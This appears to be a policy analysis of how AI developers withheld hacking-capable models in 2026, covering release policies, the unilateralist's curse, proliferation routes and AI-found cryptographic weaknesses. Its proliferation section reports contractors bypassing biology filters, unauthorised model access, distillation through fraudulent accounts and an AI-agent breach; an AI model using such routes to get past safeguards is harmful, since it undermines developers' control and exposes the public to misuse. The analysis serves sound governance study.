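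Access has widened since then. A later version, Fable 5.1, lets every user search source code for flaws, according to its system card, but safeguards still block riskier requests. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of vetted access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Mythos Preview never had a general release.

### How OpenAI has handled the same choice

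OpenAI made an early attempt to withhold a model in February 2019, when it published only a small version of GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing news articles. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates had already published their own copy of the full model in August. Many researchers had dismissed the delay as publicity, and the lack of evident misuse probably made later warnings easier to doubt.

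OpenAI released the smaller versions of GPT-2 first because it could not take back weights once it had published them. In 2026 it was running its models as a service, so it could give different users different levels of access. Schneier reported in April that OpenAI had responded to the attention around Mythos Preview by saying that its own new model was just as frightening and would not be released to the general public either. Yet GPT-5.5 was generally available by the end of the month. Axios describes OpenAI's approach to its models with strong hacking skills as similar to Anthropic's, with unrestricted access only for vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

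The two companies therefore reached much the same arrangement in different ways. Anthropic kept a whole model from the public for two months, including its abilities in writing, science and ordinary programming. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sooner and held back only unrestricted use of its hacking skills. By 9 June both were selling their strongest models to the public while reserving the most dangerous uses for people they had vetted. This arrangement lets a developer earn most of the revenue and keep some control over misuse, so a future developer will probably choose it too if it trusts its safeguards.

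### What company policies require

Many developers have published policies on what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic wrote the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance. The main duties to wait in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies are:

| Company | Situation | Duty |
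|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic | All competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Delay until it matches or exceeds their precautions |
| OpenAI | A model reaches "High" capability | Put adequate safeguards in place before release |
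| OpenAI | A model reaches "Critical" capability | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Anthropic's duties come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, and would not have applied to Mythos Preview. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage human control, and for automated research, but none for hacking. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, for example by replacing Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview did not cross that threshold.

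Even a hacking threshold might have made little difference. Anthropic's duty to delay when it is ahead applies only if there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", and lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". GPT-5.5 proved comparable within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, so Anthropic could hardly have had that evidence. This kind of promise binds a developer most when it is far ahead, which is also when it would lose the fewest customers by waiting.

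Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were stricter. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The May 2025 version still allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the danger thresholds or had the required safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite made the strictest commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

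This is a serious argument against stopping development alone, but a weaker one against delaying a release. While Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it kept using the model internally and developed the next one. It lost some revenue that could have funded research, but it stayed at the frontier. There is also a danger that if every company agrees to hold back only when the others do, none is obliged to go first.

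Anthropic can still do more than the policy requires, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). If it decides to go ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks anyway, it must publish its reasoning about them and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to privately use competition as an excuse, but they do not prevent the release.

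OpenAI's policy covers hacking. A model reaches the High level if, for instance, it automates the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards for a model, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. The policy dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it was still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

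The duty can weaken if a rival moves first. When OpenAI introduced the current version, it said that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and determine that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can loosen its requirements, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

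The strictest rule was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the 2025 text, if a model is at the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The text is less clear about a model that only might be at that level. The public could use GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so whatever OpenAI did in between, it kept the Astra line from the public for less than four months after the warning.

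### Why one careful developer is not enough

Suppose five developers have the same dangerous capability. All of them mean well, and each independently decides whether releasing it would do more good than harm. One release is enough to make it available to others, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic developer. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

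The curse requires only honest mistakes. Imagine that a release would in fact do net harm, but each developer's estimate of the harm contains some random error. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true harm is about 1.3 times their standard deviation, each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is worthwhile. When n developers judge independently, the chance that at least one releases is:

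1 − 0.9^n

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of releasing the capability, the chance that at least one releases it is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. If one of them will never release it, the chance falls only to 34% with five developers and 61% with ten. To bring the overall chance down to 10% with ten developers, each would have to cut its own chance to about 1%.

Developers are likely to make similar mistakes, because they read the same research, hire from the same pool of experts and may get the same warnings from governments. If they always made the same decision, the chance of a release would be 10% however many developers there were. Real developers are somewhere between that and full independence, so the estimates of 41% and 65%, which assume independence, are too high if the other assumptions hold.

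Developers also react to one another. One company's restraint may encourage others, as Anthropic hopes, and OpenAI's announcement in April might be an example. But once one company has released a dangerous model, the others have less reason to wait, and OpenAI's policy explicitly allows it to reconsider its safeguards. The formula gives only the chance of a first release, not of the releases that may follow.

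Developers also differ in how careful they are. If four of the five would never release and the fifth has a 50% chance of doing so, the average is still 10%, but the chance of a release is 50%, compared with 41% if each had a 10% chance. A developer that decides against release may face the same decision a month later, with more competitors and impatient customers. If each of the five had an independent 10% chance of releasing every month, the chance of at least one release within six months would be 96%.

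The formula also treats every release alike, although a closed model with good safeguards is much less dangerous than weights that anyone can download. Even if four developers choose the safer kind of release, the fifth can still make the capability available to everyone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to the others' judgement instead of acting only on their own estimate. For AI developers, this would mean sharing evidence about dangerous capabilities and agreeing on how to assess it. A small step towards this began in June, when Anthropic started drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to score how serious a jailbreak is. In the draft, the score depends on how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. A common scale would reduce honest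 disagreement about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It would do less to stop a developer that understands the risk from releasing the model anyway because it needs the revenue.

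## How does a withheld capability reach others anyway?

Even if every developer with a dangerous capability withheld it, others could get it. They could build an equivalent model, gain access to the withheld one, steal its weights, train on its answers, or learn how its developer made it. Just knowing that such a model exists may also help them.

### Rivals reach the same level

Frontier developers use similar chips and methods, so when one reaches a new level of capability, others are often close behind, even without its help. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models already had similar hacking ability before Mythos Preview. Nolan recounts that in February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking and the first it had trained directly to find software flaws. In the same week, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could find previously unknown flaws in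 real software.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it thought another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skill, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 23 days later. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10.

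Anthropic's lead may have been larger than those scores suggest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts per model are too few to measure the difference well. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes on The Last Ones at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 more than a third of the time.

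AISI also estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a developer whose model manages tasks half as long as the leader's is 4.7 months behind, and one whose model manages tasks 10% shorter is about three weeks behind. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the trend predicted. If progress has sped up for good, the same difference in task length now means a shorter lag.

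Parallel development therefore cut Anthropic's exclusive lead from an expected six months or more to about three weeks. Criminals did not gain the capability as a result, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards. Such safeguards seem to have had some effect. In Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), every case of malicious hacking between December 2025 and August 2026 involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. But the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

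Each rival that develops the capability also gives thieves another company to steal it from. A chip shortage or a rival's own caution can slow parallel development, but the first developer controls neither.

### Leaks and unauthorised access

A developer has to let people use a model to test it, improve it or share it with defenders. Any of these people can leak information about the model or pass on their access.

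The leak of March 2026 exposed only information, from which a rival could learn that Anthropic was ahead but not how to catch up. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them from Anthropic's website. The system behind the site made uploaded files public unless somebody marked them private. Anthropic said the files did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. A draft announcement among them described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

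According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, a handful of outsiders in a private online chat began using Mythos Preview itself on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group collects information about unreleased models and proved its access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. The group still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later.

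The group reportedly did not use Mythos Preview for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected the company's core systems. Neither outlet reported that the group had copied the weights.

Anthropic's August risk report probably describes the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors who labelled data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data. The Next Web does not connect this incident to the earlier story, but the month, the setting and the two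 weeks all match.

The risk report also disclosed a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 workers at outside vendors used Anthropic's models without the biology filters. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

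Leaks are hard to avoid when so many people have access. David Lindner, head of information security at the company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview and that a leak "was bound to happen". If each of 3,000 people independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing on access, the chance that at least one does is 26%. With 50,000 people, it is over 99%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in, but his only evidence was how easily a group of hobbyists had done so.

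The chat group gained access on the day of the announcement. Unauthorised access is the easiest kind of proliferation to reverse, though, since the developer can cut it off once it finds out. A developer can also make it less likely by limiting the number of people with access, applying the same filters to contractors as to customers, and keeping complete records of use. But limiting the number of people with access conflicts with the purpose of a programme like Project Glasswing, which helps more defenders as it grows. In late April the White House urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, Axios reports, but in June the company added about 150 organisations.

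### Stolen weights

Someone who copies a closed model's weights can use the model as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight one, because the developer's filters and monitoring are not part of the weights. Running a very large model still takes many expensive chips, which is a serious obstacle for an ordinary criminal but not for a powerful state.

Researchers usually describe protection against theft with a scale from the think tank RAND, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024. It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer could probably stop:

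- **Level 1** stops only amateurs, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.
- **Level 3** stops more capable attackers, such as crime syndicates and insiders, according to the same talk.
- **Level 5** could plausibly stop "top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions", in the words of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI data centres.

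Levels 2 and 4 fall in between. At any level, a developer has many lines of attack to defend against. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the company of one of the RAND report's authors, counts 38 distinct ones.

Anthropic does not claim it can stop a determined state. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, explains that Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack with chains of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. Its protections are probably at about level 3 on RAND's security scale, or slightly below. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the policy names level 4 in its recommendations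 for the whole industry.

The protections include requiring two people to approve any access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the system. The limit works because the files are so large. At one byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 3 terabytes. If data can leave at only one megabyte per second, copying the model takes about 35 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. Anthropic listed ten protections but blacked out its caveats on six of them, so outsiders cannot judge how well its protections work.

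In October 2026, Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, searched for weaknesses at Anthropic under Anthropic's programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. Its AI agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages in less than 12 hours, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. They got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies.

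凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives more of Anthropic's side. Cathedral first spent several days failing to break directly into Anthropic's own software, and it never reached the weights or the code of the AI systems. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. Alex Stamos, a security expert who reviewed Cathedral's findings for the *Washington Post*, still thought the problems were significant. Cathedral is a small company that used AI agents and got through only the outer defences, whereas a state could spend years on the same task and would not report what it found.

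Restricted model weights have leaked before. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA language model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta had sent copies to many outsiders, whereas Anthropic's partners use Mythos Preview through a service without receiving its weights.

Stealing a model gives the thief its capabilities immediately. A state that copied Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement would have had it 212 days before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became available. The state would probably have kept the model to itself, so ordinary criminals would not have gained the capability any sooner. But defenders might not have known that an attacker already had it.

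### Distillation

In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The answers are most useful when they show the steps the stronger model took, because the follower's model can learn how to do a task as well as what the result should be. The follower skips much of the work of figuring out how to teach these skills, but it still needs a capable model of its own to train.

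In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude by generating over 16 million exchanges with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 or more exchanges and clearly improves the follower's model at coding, hacking or biology. The alleged total in February was about 1,600 times that number of exchanges.

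Anthropic has also tested how much a follower can learn this way. It trained basic models on real exchanges to measure the effect of its defences, which replace much of the visible reasoning in those exchanges with summaries. Models trained on the protected exchanges gained clearly less in coding and hacking, while the results in biology were mixed. This suggests that unprotected exchanges teach hacking skills. At the time of the report, the defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.

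It is much harder to tell how far distillation explains why open-weight models are so close behind closed ones. The earlier formula gives a rough upper limit. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls fourfold each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computation needs about 20 months to catch up, but open-weight models have recently trailed by about four months. In four months, more efficient training makes up for a factor of only 1.6 of that tenfold gap, so something else must make up for the remaining factor of about 6. Distillation would shorten the window by 16 months if it accounted for all of that remaining factor, and by eight if it accounted for half on a logarithmic scale.

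Part of that factor probably has other explanations, such as training runs that differ less in size than total budgets do. Followers also learn from published research, and some tune their models to do well on the tests used in the comparison.

Direct copying also does not easily explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill. Mythos Preview was never open to the public, and Fable 5 passed hacking requests to an older model, so Moonshot could hardly have collected many examples of Anthropic's newest models writing exploits. Yet AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5 about five months after Mythos 5's release. Moonshot may have copied general coding skill and gained hacking skill as a result, learned from another company's model, or done most of the work itself.

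American and Chinese developers both have an interest in how much copying explains. If it explains most of a competitor's success, American developers have a stronger case for government help against it, while Chinese developers would rather have credit for their own research. The evidence so far suggests that copying has a modest effect, which is larger for general skills than for those the leader's filters block.

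Withholding a model is the best protection. After release, a developer can verify customers, look for accounts that seem to collect the model's outputs automatically, and hide the model's reasoning. These measures slow a follower down, but none of them stops a patient follower with many accounts.

### Methods and the people who know them

A follower that learns how the leader trained its model can repeat the process more cheaply. Such knowledge is harder to guard than weights, which are files that a company can lock away. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that useful methods are spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories. Someone can reveal a method in a short conversation or a few lines of code. The researchers identify 44 lines of attack on this knowledge, compared with 38 on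 weights.

Staff take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Their old employer can forbid them to take documents, but they still remember which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so the two companies, which reached the Mythos level within weeks of each other, had experience in common.

Methods also get out by accident and through spying. Days after the Mythos leak, Anthropic mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). The tool's design could help competitors build similar ones, though the model itself was not released. The messages that Cathedral reached included staff discussions of advanced models. In October the authorities arrested a man accused of bugging a conference room used by OpenAI's executives, according to Tangermann. If the accusation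 is true, this is spying that protecting model weights would not prevent.

Developers also publish methods on purpose. Carlini and colleagues described how they used Mythos Preview to find flaws, including the length of their instructions. Defenders needed these details to use similar models well, but they would be equally useful to an attacker who already had a strong enough model.

The earlier comparison of 809 models suggested that a follower without the leaders' proprietary techniques takes about twice as long to catch up. If all those techniques became known, the follower's delay would therefore fall by about half, though it would still have to do its own training run.

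Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge so that few people know a complete method. This takes little effort at the lower levels of protection, and RAND thinks many frontier developers may already do most of what is needed. Stopping a highly capable state could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work, some of which would take years to prepare. These measures would slow the developer's research, since its staff could no longer discuss their work freely.

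### The announcement itself

A developer that announces a new capability tells everyone that it is possible. Suppose a rival thinks an expensive project to build the same capability has a 20% chance of working, and the announcement raises this to 90%. The rival should now be willing to spend up to 4.5 times as much on it. It also knows roughly what size and kind of model succeeded, so it wastes less effort on other approaches. Thieves and spies learn from the announcement which company is worth attacking.

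The announcement of Mythos Preview cannot explain why GPT-5.5 followed so soon. AISI's results for GPT-5.5 came 23 days after the announcement and 35 days after the leak. A large training run takes about three months, so OpenAI must have started well before either date. The news could at most have affected the final stages of training or the decision to release.

The announcement may have had more influence on developers further behind. Moonshot had seven months between the announcement and the release of its weights, which was long enough to change its plans, but no public evidence shows that it did. Hacking skill also tends to come with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every developer was already pursuing, so the announcement probably sped rivals up only a little. An announcement would matter more for a capability that nobody expected, or one that required an unusual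 method.

The chat group gained access on the day of the announcement, which suggests that publicity can also attract intruders. This is weak evidence, because the group's members were already looking for unreleased models and the leak had revealed the model's name twelve days earlier.

A developer can limit this effect by announcing what a model can do without explaining how it made the model. It can also delay the announcement, but then defenders who are not its partners have less time to prepare. It also cannot count on choosing the date. The existence of Mythos stayed secret for only 30 days after Anthropic's staff began using it.

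### Which routes matter most

The routes below are ordered by how much they give an attacker, from most to least. The times for distillation and methods are rough estimates from the calculations above.

| Route | What others get | Time it can take off the window | How far the first developer can control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The full model, permanently and without filters | All that remains, for the thief | Fairly well against criminals, poorly against states |
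| Unauthorised access | Use of the full model until the developer notices | All that remains, while the access lasts | Well |
| Parallel development | A different model at the same level | Most of the exclusive lead: 23 days instead of six months or more for Mythos Preview | Not at all |
| Distillation | Some of the model's skills | Up to 16 months for a follower with a tenth of the computation | Well before release, only partly afterwards |
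| Methods and staff | Help in training their own model | Up to half of a follower's delay | Poorly |
| Announcement | Knowledge that the capability is possible | Unknown, probably little for hacking | Well, until somebody leaks the news |

Anthropic warned in its August report, according to rud.is's summary, that stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive. Withholding a model completely has the same effect, because theft is then one of the few ways left to get it. A developer should therefore protect its weights better before it restricts access.

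Parallel development is the most likely of these routes to end a developer's exclusive lead, because it requires neither a mistake by the developer nor a crime by anyone else. Perfect security at Anthropic would have kept the chat group out, but it would not have stopped GPT-5.5 from arriving in April.

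## Can a secret finding stay secret if others can rediscover it?

A developer that keeps a dangerous model private must also decide what to do with the model's findings. A finding is a specific result, such as a flaw in a browser or an attack on a cipher, as opposed to the general ability to break into software. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this decision in 2026, when each discovered weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. They could keep their models and methods private, but they could not stop others from studying the same encryption.

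### What makes a finding hard to contain

A large model takes up terabytes, but a finding may take up only a few pages, so a limit on outgoing data that would slow the theft of a model by weeks would delay a one-megabyte document by about a second. People who have learned a proof will also still know it after the developer bans them from using its model.

Once written, an exploit for a typical software flaw runs on an ordinary computer. Attacks on ciphers vary more in the computation they need, and some would take more than anybody has.

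A finding also concerns something the developer doesn't control. The weights of an unreleased model exist only on its developer's machines, but a flaw in Firefox is in every copy of Firefox, and a weakness in a cipher is a mathematical fact. Anyone with a good enough model can find either one, even if the developer's notes never leak.

But a finding can lose its value. Once users have installed a fix for a software flaw, an attacker gains little from knowing about the flaw, although the model that found it can look for another.

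### What Anthropic published about lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the encryption relies on problems about the grid that are very hard to solve. Some systems use grids with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient but may give an attacker more to exploit. Two US standards, ML-KEM for encryption keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use these structured lattices.

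Anthropic's main result was a quantum algorithm that attacks some structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component, while an exponential attack would grow like 2^n. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 increases the steps from 2^64 to 2^81 for the quasi-polynomial attack and from 2^256 to 2^512 for the exponential one.

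The two standards are still safe from this attack because they keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, which greatly increases the computation the attack requires. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though perhaps not in ways that threaten real systems. It welcomed the research and asked AI companies to share even their failed attacks, since a system that has resisted a serious attempt deserves more trust.

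Anthropic had shown the results to several members of the group on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them, and the secret began to leak in that time. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, recounts that a cryptocurrency executive posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title as proof that he knew it. Nobody can run a good hash backwards, but anyone can guess a title, hash the guess and compare the hashes. Michael DeBono recovered the full title this way with help from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable. The title named the type of attack and the kinds of lattice. Although a hash protects a long report well, it protects a short phrase poorly if experts or their AI systems can list the likely candidates.

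### The findings that stayed unpublished

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications, urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. These discoveries were separate from the lattice results.

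Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". The companies had reported them to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They named no algorithm and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public.

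*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the secret had lasted since the summer, or roughly three to six months. Google had also told the government about faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent than the other two companies. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The findings therefore seem to have been a promising route to an attack, but anyone who learned of them would still have needed a lot of computing power to carry it out.

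More people learned of the findings as the warning spread. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected several reactions. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had been "briefed on something" and advised people to assume it concerned RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used kinds of encryption. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed. Defenders can use such hints to decide what to replace, but rivals can also use them to decide where to search. The joint statement narrowed the search further by saying that the weaknesses were in the mathematics and ruling out the new US standards.

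An attack on a cipher also has to stay secret longer than a software flaw does. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Suppose a company changes its encryption in 2027 and a foreign agency rediscovers the attack in 2030. The agency can't read messages the company sent after the change, but it may be able to read those it recorded in 2026.

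### Would a pause in research help?

The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the agency made the request weeks earlier and wanted to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA was disputing the reports.

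In their joint statement, the companies promised to strengthen safeguards so that their commercial and internal models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement did not mention a pause. Because any user of a comparable model might rediscover the weakness, the companies are in effect protecting the finding by limiting the capability behind it. Their safeguards cannot affect other developers' models.

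The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued against slowing the research. She accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully and give people time to respond, but thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. If American researchers stop, an adversary can still make the same discovery, and defenders will know less about it. She adds that people trust today's ciphers largely because researchers have spent decades attacking them openly.

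Her conclusion depends on how an adversary would get the finding. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. A pause protects against theft, because nobody can steal research that hasn't been done. But it would not stop a Chinese developer from making the discovery with its own model, and the United States would then lack an early warning. As more developers acquire models that can do such work, rediscovery becomes more likely and the case for a pause gets weaker.

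Still, secrecy can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027. Keeping the weaknesses secret until then would protect their new traffic even if somebody rediscovers them in 2028. Prince told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that this scare was only the start and that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics behind internet security.

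### How long earlier secrets lasted

Governments and companies have kept important technical discoveries private before:

| Secret | First holder | Next to reach it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| The method now called RSA | GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
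| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |
| A working atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |

In 1970 James Ellis, a researcher at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, heard about the problem in 1973 and reportedly solved it in about half an hour. American academics later worked out both the idea and the method independently. GCHQ acknowledged its earlier work only in December 1997. The method had by then been public for about 20 years, so the secrecy had hidden little more than who found it first.

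IBM's secret lasted the longest. While designing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the US government adopted in the 1970s, IBM's researchers learned of a powerful general attack in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference passes through the cipher. IBM strengthened its cipher against the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, which already knew the technique, kept it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that the company had known about it and kept it secret.

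The atomic bomb was closer to a capability than a finding, because a country that knew the design still needed uranium, reactors and years of industrial work. Even so, the American monopoly ended sooner than US officials expected. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years. In July 1949, less than two months before the first Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Soviet spies had supplied details of the American design, and historians often credit them with saving the Soviet program a year or two. Anthropic similarly overestimated its lead when it expected to be at least six months ahead of its rivals.

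These intervals probably overstate how long a secret is safe, because they measure the time until somebody published a discovery or tested a bomb in a way that others could detect. A Soviet cryptographer might have found differential cryptanalysis in 1980 and kept quiet too. We also can't count the secrets that leaked or were rediscovered so quickly that nobody remembers them as secrets.

They are also a poor guide to AI findings because so few people were searching. In the early 1970s hardly anyone outside government and a few companies did serious research on ciphers. An AI developer in 2026 has several rivals with similar models, and each can run many copies of its model on the same problem. The half-hour Cocks needed to solve the problem is perhaps the most relevant number in the record. Seeing that it was worth solving had taken much longer, and once there is a public warning about RSA,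 everyone knows that it is worth another look.

### How often people find the same software flaw

The data on rediscovery is better for software flaws, because many people search the same programs. Two studies from 2017 reached very different estimates of how often different people find the same flaw.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits used flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical year, and under 1% within 90 days.

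In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws reported in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They looked for separate reports of the same flaw and estimated that 15–20% of flaws are found by at least two people within a year. For Android, the share was already 20% after 90 days.

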